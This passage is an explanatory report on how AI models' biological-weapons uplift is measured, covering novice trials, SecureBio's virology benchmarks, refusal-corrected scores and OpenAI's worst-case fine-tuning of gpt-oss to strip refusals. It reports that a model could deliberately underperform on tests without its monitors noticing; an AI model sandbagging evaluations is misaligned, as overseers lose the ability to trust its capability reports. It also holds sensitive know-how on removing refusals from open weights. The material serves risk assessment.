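Brent and McKelvey instead held long conversations about a laboratory task involving a known virus with three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They judged that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They circulated a first version in June 2025, and RAND published the final one that December in a series of expert perspectives on policy.

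The 2025 paper does not show that RAND changed its mind or that the 2024 result was wrong. The two reports have different authors, and the newer models were about a year ahead of the older ones. Mouton and colleagues measured whether a chatbot improved people's plans, while Brent and McKelvey examined whether a model could give accurate guidance to people able to judge it. Brent and McKelvey recruited no beginners, had no internet-only group and had no one carry out the instructions. A beginner might not know what to ask, as the MIT exercise showed when the researchers obtained answers their participants had missed.

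Llama 3.1 405B's inclusion still matters for open weights because, if Brent and McKelvey judged its answers correctly, people have been able to download a model with this knowledge since 2024. How dangerous that is depends on whether someone without training could use the answers.

### Can words replace laboratory experience?

Safety assessments often assume that beginners lack the tacit knowledge to carry out even good instructions. Brent and McKelvey think this assumption has made the assessments too reassuring. They argue that much of what people call tacit knowledge can be broken down into parts that a model can describe in words. They call these parts "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures.

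Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for his 2011 attack without scientific training. He learned from online sources and worked through repeated practical problems, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia review of their paper. They argue that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

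Breivik shows that a determined person can teach himself difficult technical work, but he is only one case, and Brent and McKelvey chose him because he succeeded. People who tried something similar and failed leave less of a record. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to work with living material. Breivik also had no AI, so if the internet and persistence were enough for him, a model may add less than Brent and McKelvey suggest.

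In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues that tacit knowledge matters. She describes how Soviet scientists designed an anthrax weapon in Russia and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce the weapon. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the original designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to the new site took years of further testing. She also argues that a beginner can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even correct advice doesn't give anyone laboratory skills.

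The Soviet case has its own limits. The factory was making a weapon for a state, and a smaller project might avoid some of its problems. Its staff also had nobody to ask between the designers' visits, whereas a person with a chatbot can ask a question whenever something goes wrong. The case's relevance to AI depends on whether the designers mostly explained things, which a model might also do, or mostly showed people how to do them.

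Some kinds of tacit knowledge are probably easier to replace than others. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Sandbrink expected AI to help little with physical skills such as handling a pipette. He thought it could help more with adjustments that scientists haven't written down but could explain, and with combining knowledge from several fields. Ouagrham-Gormley is more doubtful that AI can help combine knowledge, because she thinks a team that works together develops expertise that no single member has. Later trials with novices in real laboratories provide better evidence on this than either historical case.

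### Weak evidence and the burden of proof

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research available before RAND's second report. They found that public concern went beyond what the science supported. Theories of how a model would lead to an attack were often speculative, and methods for testing them were immature. An early exercise with students, by Soice and colleagues, had no internet-only comparison. The RAND and OpenAI studies had one and found no significant gain from access to a model. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving enough detail for others to check it. Gryphon Scientific had taken part in three of these four studies, so those three were not fully independent of each other.

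Peppin and colleagues also knew of no experiment that connected better access to information with success at the later stages of an attack. They recommended studying the whole process of an attack, including the materials, skills and facilities. They warned readers not to treat their findings as a dismissal of the risk, which they expected to arise in the future.

Peppin and colleagues think existing tests are too weak to justify alarm. Brent and McKelvey are equally critical of the tests, but think they are too weak to justify reassurance. Both criticisms can be correct, because a small study that finds no significant effect supports neither a strong warning nor an assurance of safety.

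The remaining disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues quote the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden on people who warn of danger. Anthropic's policy puts it on the developer. Open weights make the choice harder because a release can't be undone, but restricting one has definite drawbacks while the danger is uncertain.

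More data would help, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that researchers keep key evidence about attackers, their technical difficulties and the safety tests confidential to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore have to take developers' conclusions largely on trust, as with Amodei's claim about DeepSeek.

### When public information counts as new help

The claim that a model only repeats public information is most convincing for simple facts. *Propaganda or Science* gives the example of gunpowder, whose recipe anyone can find in an encyclopedia. There is no point in a model refusing to provide it if finding it elsewhere involves "only a little inconvenience". The claim is less convincing for a long technical project. Every fact can be public without anyone having put the right ones together, and the relevant papers may use different equipment, leave out steps or contradict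 each other.

A model can give people new help by collecting, ordering and correcting public information, just as a tutor can help students do more by explaining textbooks they already own. Uplift studies measure this help directly by comparing how people perform with and without a model, so the results count whether or not any single fact was secret.

The models of 2023 were bad at helping with written plans. One RAND team said its chatbot "just saves time" and that a paper would supply 90% of what it needed. Another thought the work of checking answers might cancel out the benefit. Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 showed that models were much better at this by 2025, so the 2024 studies are no longer a good guide to how much a model adds to a written plan.

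A better plan may still not lead to a successful attack. *Propaganda or Science* argues that if information is only 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove only 0.1% of it. That would be true if difficulty meant hours of work, but the chances of meeting several requirements multiply. As an invented example, suppose someone has a 1 in 2 chance of finding adequate information and a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting every other requirement. Perfect information would double the overall chance of success, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, even though information was by far the easiest part. The risk would still be small because the other obstacles remain.

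Those obstacles may also shrink. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing could make equipment and materials less of a barrier, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get past the other barriers. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND team has been studying how AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, could reduce the expertise someone needs.

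Sandbrink suggested that an AI assistant could also make laboratory work seem more achievable, so that more people attempt it and one eventually succeeds. *Propaganda or Science* replies that online videos and community laboratories could have the same effect. The only evidence from these early studies is OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 did not make the tasks seem easier, but the participants in that study were not deciding whether to attempt anything.

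Developers have also begun to compare new open-weight models with older ones instead of with the internet. In November 2026, Reflection AI called Beam's marginal contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". That comparison can help a developer decide whether to release one model, but it can't show that open-weight models as a whole are safe. If each of ten releases gave people 5% more help than the last, every developer could call its contribution small, but the help available would rise by 63% in total.

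Most of the other disagreements are factual, and experiments could settle them. Researchers could give beginners a harmless laboratory project lasting months, let some use a model and others only the internet, and record where they get stuck. If the internet-only group mostly failed to find or understand information, a model could help. If both groups failed at the lab work despite having correct instructions, Ouagrham-Gormley would have the better case. Researchers would also need to count the model's errors and how many of them the beginners noticed.

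A third group could consult a human expert, but only by text message, to show roughly how much written advice can achieve. If this group did no better than people with only the internet, a model that knew more biology would probably not help beginners much either. If it did far better, tacit knowledge would be a weaker barrier than those who emphasize it think, and researchers could measure how close models come to the expert.

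## The Virology Capabilities Test and tests of rare knowledge

Trials with people take so long that several new models may appear before one ends. Testing a model on its own is much quicker, and it can partly answer critics who think chatbots only repeat what is easy to find online. Experts write questions that a web search does not answer, and researchers count how many the model gets right. Anthropic's test of DeepSeek apparently worked this way, but Amodei gave no details. SecureBio has explained how it built its own version, the Virology Capabilities Test, and has published scores for many models.

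### Questions that search does not answer

The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, 221 of which include an image. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. They had almost six years of research experience on average, and SecureBio recruited many of them at a virology conference. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. Finally, SecureBio gave the questions to non-experts and removed any that they could answer by searching the web.

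The last step makes this a test of rare knowledge. It shows only that some non-experts with a search engine failed to find the answers, which doesn't prove that the answers are secret. SecureBio thinks models have pieced them together from papers, online forums and patents.

SecureBio focused on methods that could aid vaccine research but could also be misused. It left out general laboratory techniques and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

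To get a human score for comparison, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the fields they said they knew best. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an article by people involved in the test, adds that nobody answered questions they had written or reviewed. The experts averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet.

The scoring rule partly explains why virologists score so low. Each question lists several statements, and a person or model gets credit only for choosing every correct one and no incorrect ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that every question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the virologist would get 0.74⁵, or 22%, of questions right. A model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time would get 0.85⁵, or 44%. The model's score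 is twice as high, although its accuracy on each statement is only 11 percentage points higher. Random guessing would score about 3%, since five statements allow 32 combinations.

Experts also disagree with each other. The test's correct answers are those a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio found individual experts worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. Models have learned from the whole field, so they may reproduce the common view better than any one specialist. But a scientist with a failed experiment would normally ask several colleagues. In March 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for SecureBio to test groups of experts working together, which would be a more demanding comparison for the models.

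### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, a year before Amodei's interview about DeepSeek. SecureBio learned this only later, once it had a test to give the model. Scores have risen steadily since.

| Model | Score | Share of experts it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, early 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
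| OpenAI's o3, early 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint, April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | about 54% | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 checkpoint, a version of the model saved before its release, scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested until then. Only it and Gemini 3.1 Pro had outscored every expert. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored even higher, at 57.4%, in the company's own testing.

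A model can outscore every expert and still get almost half the questions wrong. Some of those failures come from the scoring rule, which marks a whole question wrong if the model misjudges one statement. Others may come from errors in the answer key. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and it acknowledged that expert knowledge is becoming a less reliable standard.

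### World Class Biology

SecureBio built a harder test, World Class Biology, for knowledge that only a few specialists hold. Its 96 text-only questions cover subjects such as experimental design and specialised biological mechanisms. Models have to write an answer instead of choosing from a list, and graders check it for points that a correct answer must contain and errors it must avoid. PhD-level biologists average just under 14%.

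SecureBio's executive director, Ben Mueller, explains in a joint post with Donoughe, *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, that success often depends on insights that are unpublished or hard to search for. A model is unlikely to have read an unpublished insight, so if it answers such a question correctly, it probably reasoned from related research. World Class Biology therefore measures reasoning as well as memory. It is also the closest public counterpart to the test Amodei described, although it covers much more than weapons.

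The April checkpoint of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio put that about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. That is higher than 53.2%, probably because the released version did better than the checkpoint or because SecureBio tested it differently.

Scores can also rise because a model saw similar questions in training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that this makes models look more capable than they are. SecureBio tries to prevent this by keeping World Class Biology private, along with two tests modelled on the Virology Capabilities Test. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with viruses that experts consider especially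 open to misuse. Keeping the tests private also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are good.

### How refusals distort scores

A model earns no marks for a question it refuses to answer, so its score can understate its ability. SecureBio therefore also reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which count only the questions a model answered. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 48 right, its raw score is 48% and its corrected score is 48 ÷ 80 = 60%.

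The correction assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. That may be wrong, because models don't refuse at random. GPT-5.2 Pro has a corrected score of 63.2% on World Class Biology but refused about 16% of the questions, so it got about 53% of the whole test right. If it had answered every question, its score could have been anywhere from 53% to 69%. Its apparent lead over the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, which refused 4.9%, may be partly due to which questions it refused.

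The corrected score means little when a model's refusal rate is very high. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the human pathogen questions, though it did better than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on those it answered. On a test of 100 questions, that refusal rate would leave fewer than ten answers to score.

SecureBio found that, in tasks that involved using biological software, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint sometimes gave a refusal followed by a partly correct solution. Scoring every such attempt as zero would understate what a user could get from the model.

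Researchers can avoid much of this by testing a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. SecureBio did so with GPT-5.6 Sol on a task about screening DNA orders. The ordinary version refused the task, while the version without refusals set a new record. For open-weight models, the result without refusals is more relevant because users can remove refusals cheaply.

### Open-weight models beside closed ones

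In early 2025 there was little public information about what biological information DeepSeek's models could provide. Ho and Berg looked at eight leading developers that June and found no sign that DeepSeek or Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had released anything about biological risk tests.

The best early comparison is in OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). OpenAI and SecureBio evaluated specially trained versions of gpt-oss on four tests, including the virology test and World Class Biology. On average, these versions scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. R1-0528 was therefore only a few points behind o3, a closed model released the month before. The comparison did not include the January version of R1, which was current when Amodei spoke. OpenAI also left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking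 because they were released after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

In November 2026, Reflection AI provided much better evidence by running SecureBio's tests on its own model, Beam, and 12 other open-weight models. The table compares some of the results with SecureBio's figures for OpenAI's closed models from earlier that year.

| Test | Score that beats a typical expert | Closed models | Open-weight models |
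|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | GPT-5.5 checkpoint 56.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol about 60% | Kimi K3 59.3%, Qwen 3.8 Max 59% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | GPT-5.5 checkpoint 64.7% | Beam 61%, GLM-5.2 60.7%; Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max 60% each |
| World Class Biology | 14% | GPT-5.5 checkpoint 53.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 68% | Kimi K3 47.9%, Qwen 3.8 Max 43.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.2%, GLM-5.3 37.5% |

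On routine molecular biology, the best open-weight models have practically caught up. They are also close on human pathogens, although GPT-5.5's April score comes from an earlier release of that test than the July 2026 one Reflection AI used. On World Class Biology, Kimi K3 is 20 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and the DeepSeek and GLM models are about 30 points behind. The lag between open and closed models therefore seems longest for the rarest knowledge, which is the kind that worried Amodei. Even so, all four models score more than twice as high as a typical PhD biologist.

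Reflection AI's virology results do not fit in the table because it used a new version of the test. That version has 279 questions, and Reflection AI ran only the 107 without images. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%, against an expert average of 21.1%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score is not comparable with the GPT-5.5 checkpoint's 52.0%, which came from the old version with its images. Reflection AI's results also don't measure how well these open-weight models read a photograph of a failed experiment. SecureBio keeps a public dashboard of its own scores, which it computes with identical settings so that comparisons are fair.

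Reflection AI had a reason to want high scores for its competitors, because its case for releasing Beam was that similar help was already available. The multiple-choice tests leave little room for bias, since a program can mark them. Grading World Class Biology requires judgement, and Reflection AI used a jury of three open-weight models, all of which were among the 13 models in the comparison. SecureBio's graders might have been stricter or more lenient, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 or 30 points.

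Small technical choices can also affect test scores. The instructions for the multiple-choice tests contained a dollar sign, which some models copied into their answers. Reflection AI removed the sign before marking. Otherwise, the marking program would have treated those answers as missing, and a tester might have concluded that the models lacked the knowledge.

### Ruling danger out and establishing it

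Ho and Berg make the main objection to treating these scores as a measure of danger. They argue that a low score is a good sign that a model adds very little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous" because an attacker needs much more than correct answers.

Ho and Berg still consider the virology test much more informative than its predecessors. Many questions in the WMDP benchmark, the earlier test of hazardous knowledge, reminded them of a science quiz. In another widely used test, models have to find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Virologists based SecureBio's questions on problems they had faced, and models have to diagnose those problems instead of recalling a fact.

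An article in AI Frontiers goes further and treats the scores as evidence of a real threat. It estimates that a few hundred virologists from leading programmes have had the relevant skills, and that they have had little wish to start a pandemic. It argues that if chatbots give those skills to hundreds of millions of people, a deliberate release becomes orders of magnitude more likely. This assumes that a model that scores well can give its user the skills. That is doubtful, because virologists who average 22% on the test can do laboratory work that a model scoring 52% has never done and that its user may be unable to do.

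A low score on the Virology Capabilities Test is reassuring only if it is well below what competent people achieve. If practising virologists average 22%, a model with a similar score could still know enough to help somebody.

The score also has to reflect the model's best effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the model to deliberately do badly on tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Because the model was following instructions, this does not suggest that models have been hiding biological knowledge. But as models get better at this, testers will need more than a low score to rule out danger.

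The questions also make the task easier than it would be in a laboratory. Cai points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the virology test covers only single exchanges, in which the model is given all the information it needs. A beginner would first have to notice that something had gone wrong and then work out which details to mention. SecureBio partly accepts this objection but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where expert advice is useful. That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because no beginners take part.

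In a wider assessment of GPT-5.5, three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning the two checkpoints. One checkpoint proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study that was still unpublished. It also misread some papers and, when a scientist asked further questions, repeated a false conclusion until someone pointed out the mistake. The scientists could catch such errors, but a beginner might not.

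SecureBio concluded that the checkpoints probably gave novices limited help because they tended to withhold practical details, and that experienced people might gain more. An open-weight model with the same knowledge and no refusals would give those details.

Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI work until 2026, holds a view of tacit knowledge closer to Brent and McKelvey's than to Ouagrham-Gormley's. His group has found that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities and the difficulty of putting their knowledge into words. Ho and Berg are also wary of treating physical skill as the decisive obstacle, since virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They add that a written test hardly accounts for an attacker's need for a well-equipped laboratory.

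In SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call it "an open question" how test scores translate into real-world risk. Peppin and colleagues asked in 2024 for tests with proper controls and realistic conditions, but question-and-answer tests still provide neither.

These tests are nevertheless losing the only use Ho and Berg accepted for them, which is ruling out danger from models that know too little. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored above a typical expert on both molecular biology and human pathogens, so they can't be ruled out this way. Writing harder questions will help only for a while, because experts can't supply answers they don't know. Donoughe proposes asking models to predict the results of new experiments, which researchers can then carry out. A good prediction would show that a model understands biology better than its examiners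 do, but not whether an untrained person could use that understanding.

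## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss before release

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, along with a study of how dangerous the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, could become if someone modified it.

### Judging what a misuser could make

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, had estimated possible harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* objects that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker can change. In OpenAI's tests, the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored about zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. An altered version scored higher than human experts, who scored roughly 20%.

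OpenAI imagined a misuser with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Few people fit that description, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one such team could supply everyone else.

OpenAI then altered gpt-oss-120b as someone planning to misuse it might. It made one version that no longer refused requests, and another that it also trained further on biology, with access to the web. It gave both versions biology tests and compared the results with those of its closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 without refusals so that the comparison would reflect ability. OpenAI did not release the altered models. The UK AI Security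 Institute calls worst-case testing of this kind "a crucial step for open-weight releases".

### The "High" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets two thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices enough help, beyond what they could get otherwise, to create a known biological threat. This is close to the weapons threshold for Anthropic's ASL-3.

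OpenAI judged o3, released in April 2025, to be below its High threshold. It treated ChatGPT Agent, released that July, as High, and did the same with GPT-5 two days after publishing gpt-oss. Treating a model as High means applying the safeguards for that threshold, which OpenAI can do as a precaution without proof that the model has reached it. OpenAI released gpt-oss less than three weeks after ChatGPT Agent, with no safeguards that a skilled user couldn't remove. These decisions were consistent only if gpt-oss was clearly less capable than ChatGPT Agent, even after someone had altered it.

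### What the tests found

The table shows how the biology-trained version of gpt-oss-120b did on OpenAI's four main tests. The expert scores come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above | No clear difference from any of the three |
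| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, on finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench, on finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Clearly above all three |

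The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge test and lower on the other three. That lead is uncertain because the study used a version of gpt-oss from shortly before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind o3 on the same test, and OpenAI also ranked o3 first in the model card. The two models performed about equally well on this kind of question.

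On SecureBio's knowledge tests, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and only a few points higher than R1-0528. In a broader assessment that included tasks and questioning by experts, SecureBio judged the model less reliable than o3 and its answers less thorough.

The results are somewhat reassuring. The altered model could supply a great deal of information but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed, which is the help a beginner would probably need most. It also couldn't read images, such as a photograph of a failed experiment. Without web access, the released version gave wrong answers to 78% of one set of short factual questions.

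OpenAI did not test gpt-oss with novices, so it had to infer from these scores whether the model would help them enough to meet the High threshold.

### How far below High?

Saying that gpt-oss was below o3 is reassuring only if o3 was well below High. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described o3 as close to the threshold. It had exceeded expert scores on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI had used for it, and fell short only on ProtocolQA. (METR's count depends on which expert score one uses for the tacit-knowledge test, since o3 beat the 63% but not the 80%.)

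One outside reviewer recommended leaving ProtocolQA out of the decision because the test only partly reflects troubleshooting in real laboratories. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. ProtocolQA was the only original test on which o3 scored below the experts, although o3 also fell short of them on the newer TroubleshootingBench.

METR asked OpenAI what scores would lead it to rate a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or the reasons for them. It said it made the final decision through "a holistic process" that also considers threats and safeguards. So although outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, they cannot tell how close either model was to High.

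METR's review was useful but narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent. As a result, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's published account. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

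The study may also have underestimated what a misuser could achieve. OpenAI acknowledged that it had limited training material and used fairly simple tools, and that someone might add more biological knowledge than it did. METR noted that the study did not consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology company that retrains the model for legitimate research and publishes the result. On the other hand, OpenAI's specialists had the company's best training methods, which most misusers would lack. Having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer also didn't raise its scores.

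### Marginal risk and the decision to release

OpenAI also considered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, meaning how much risk it would add beyond what people could already download. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had built a framework for assessing marginal risk.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk of publishing a model's weights. An analyst describes the threat, then works out how much risk and what defences would exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add, and asks how hard it would be to defend against. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions.

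OpenAI's study follows this framework only in part. It describes the misuser in detail, compares gpt-oss with existing models and lists many uncertainties. But it does not examine defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or whether a slightly better model would make them less effective. It also does not compare people who have gpt-oss with people who have only the internet. OpenAI measured a difference in test scores and inferred a difference in risk from it.

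OpenAI said it gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little once the weights were public. It found that on most tests at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. It therefore concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. This conclusion and the finding that gpt-oss was below High contributed to its decision to release the model.

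New models from competitors made the decision to release gpt-oss easier while OpenAI was still testing it. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and the altered gpt-oss was generally better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the altered model. Their arrival reduced the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, though it didn't make gpt-oss itself any safer.

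The comparison with other open-weight models was also uneven because OpenAI gave only its own model extra biology training. It therefore probably underestimated what a misuser could get from the others. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little, but it also means the models already available may have been more dangerous than their scores suggested.

Two models with equal scores can also differ in how useful they are to someone who wants to misuse them. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. DeepSeek's R1-0528 is far too large to run in either amount of memory. A model that is cheaper to run and alter could reach more people without scoring higher. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not accounted for such differences.

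### How small steps add up

If each of five releases gives people 5% more help than the one before, the help available rises by 1.05⁵ − 1, or 28%. If society should accept at most a 25% increase, the first four releases stay within the limit, at 22%, and the fifth exceeds it. But a developer that compared the fifth model only with the fourth would see only a 5% increase. The *International AI Safety Report* compares this to a frog in slowly heating water, and argues that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk is tolerable overall. Better defences could offset some of the increase, so total risk need not rise with every release.

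ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score near 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error, but an improvement of a few points could still go undetected.

OpenAI raised the same objection to its own method. It warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical even if no single release was a clear jump, and said developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Marginal risk has no fixed limit, but the High threshold can serve as one. The comparison with Kimi K2 therefore could not justify release without OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was below High.

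*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a clause in OpenAI's framework that allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and establish that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

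Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least 6 of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models in some way. The researchers think such policies could wear down safety standards. A company may overestimate a competitor's model or overlook some of its safeguards, and one careless release could lead several companies to relax their protections at once. The researchers find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

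### When an equal model is already public

The aviation comparison is flawed because a person planning a biological attack can choose any available model. Grounding an unsafe aircraft protects the people who would have flown on it, even if another unsafe aircraft keeps flying. But if Kimi K2 offers the same help as gpt-oss, withholding gpt-oss will not stop anyone who can use Kimi K2. It would still deprive researchers, hospitals and small companies of a useful model.

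This is a good argument for releasing a model that is no more capable, and no easier to use, than one already public. It does not support releasing a model more capable than any open-weight model so far. It also depends on other developers having judged well when they released the earlier models. OpenAI's baseline came partly from DeepSeek and Alibaba models, and Ho and Berg had found no sign that either company published biological risk tests.

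AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments concentrate too much on safeguards in models and should protect society at other points. Companies that sell synthetic biology services, for example, can control access to dangerous materials. Such controls work whichever model an attacker uses, a clear advantage once many capable models are public. Tse and colleagues include these defences in their own method for judging a release, so a model that is acceptable in a well-protected society could be too dangerous in a poorly protected one. However, a developer publishes weights everywhere at once, including in countries with weak controls.

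### Tests by other open-weight developers

OpenAI trained its own model further on biology and reported the results. No other open-weight developer appears to have published a study quite like it, though two developers adopted parts of the approach in 2026.

The framework by Tse and colleagues comes from Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. They call worst-case tests of altered models a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also recommend stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, and regular reviews of whether small increases in risk have added up. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because of concerns about misuse. It first gave the model to selected security partners for testing, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework explains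 how to assess a model but contains no biology results for GLM-5.3.

Reflection AI published much more data when it released Beam in November 2026. It ran SecureBio's tests on Beam and 12 other open-weight models, and held a trial with 20 people to compare the help they got from Beam and from Kimi K3. The trial is closer than a knowledge test to what the High threshold describes. But a trial that small can reliably detect only a large difference, and comparing two models can't show how much more either helps people than the internet alone.

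The fullest public biology results for Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek's V4 models come from this comparison by Reflection AI, a competitor. The scores are useful, but Reflection AI could not know what tests the other developers had run privately, or how their models had performed before refusal training.

The baseline for these comparisons has risen quickly. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 in August 2025, and Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3 fifteen months later. Each concluded that its own model added little. In between, the best open-weight models went from roughly the level of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, to about the level of GPT-5.5 on routine molecular biology. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came well before GPT-5.5, as High.

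This does not prove that Kimi K3 or Beam has reached High, because OpenAI has not published the scores it requires for High and the threshold depends on what novices can do. But OpenAI's 2025 reassurance about gpt-oss clearly doesn't apply to these models. The study predicted that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace, and that developers would then need new safeguards to keep releasing them safely.

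## Two trials that compared novices with and without AI

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 both depend on how much a model helps people with little training, which test scores only roughly indicate. Around the middle of 2025, two research groups measured this directly by giving novices difficult biology tasks and letting only some of them use leading models. Novices with models completed the main tasks in the laboratory trial no more often than those with only the internet, but in the computer-based trial they answered about three and a half times as many questions correctly as those without.

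### Eight weeks in a laboratory

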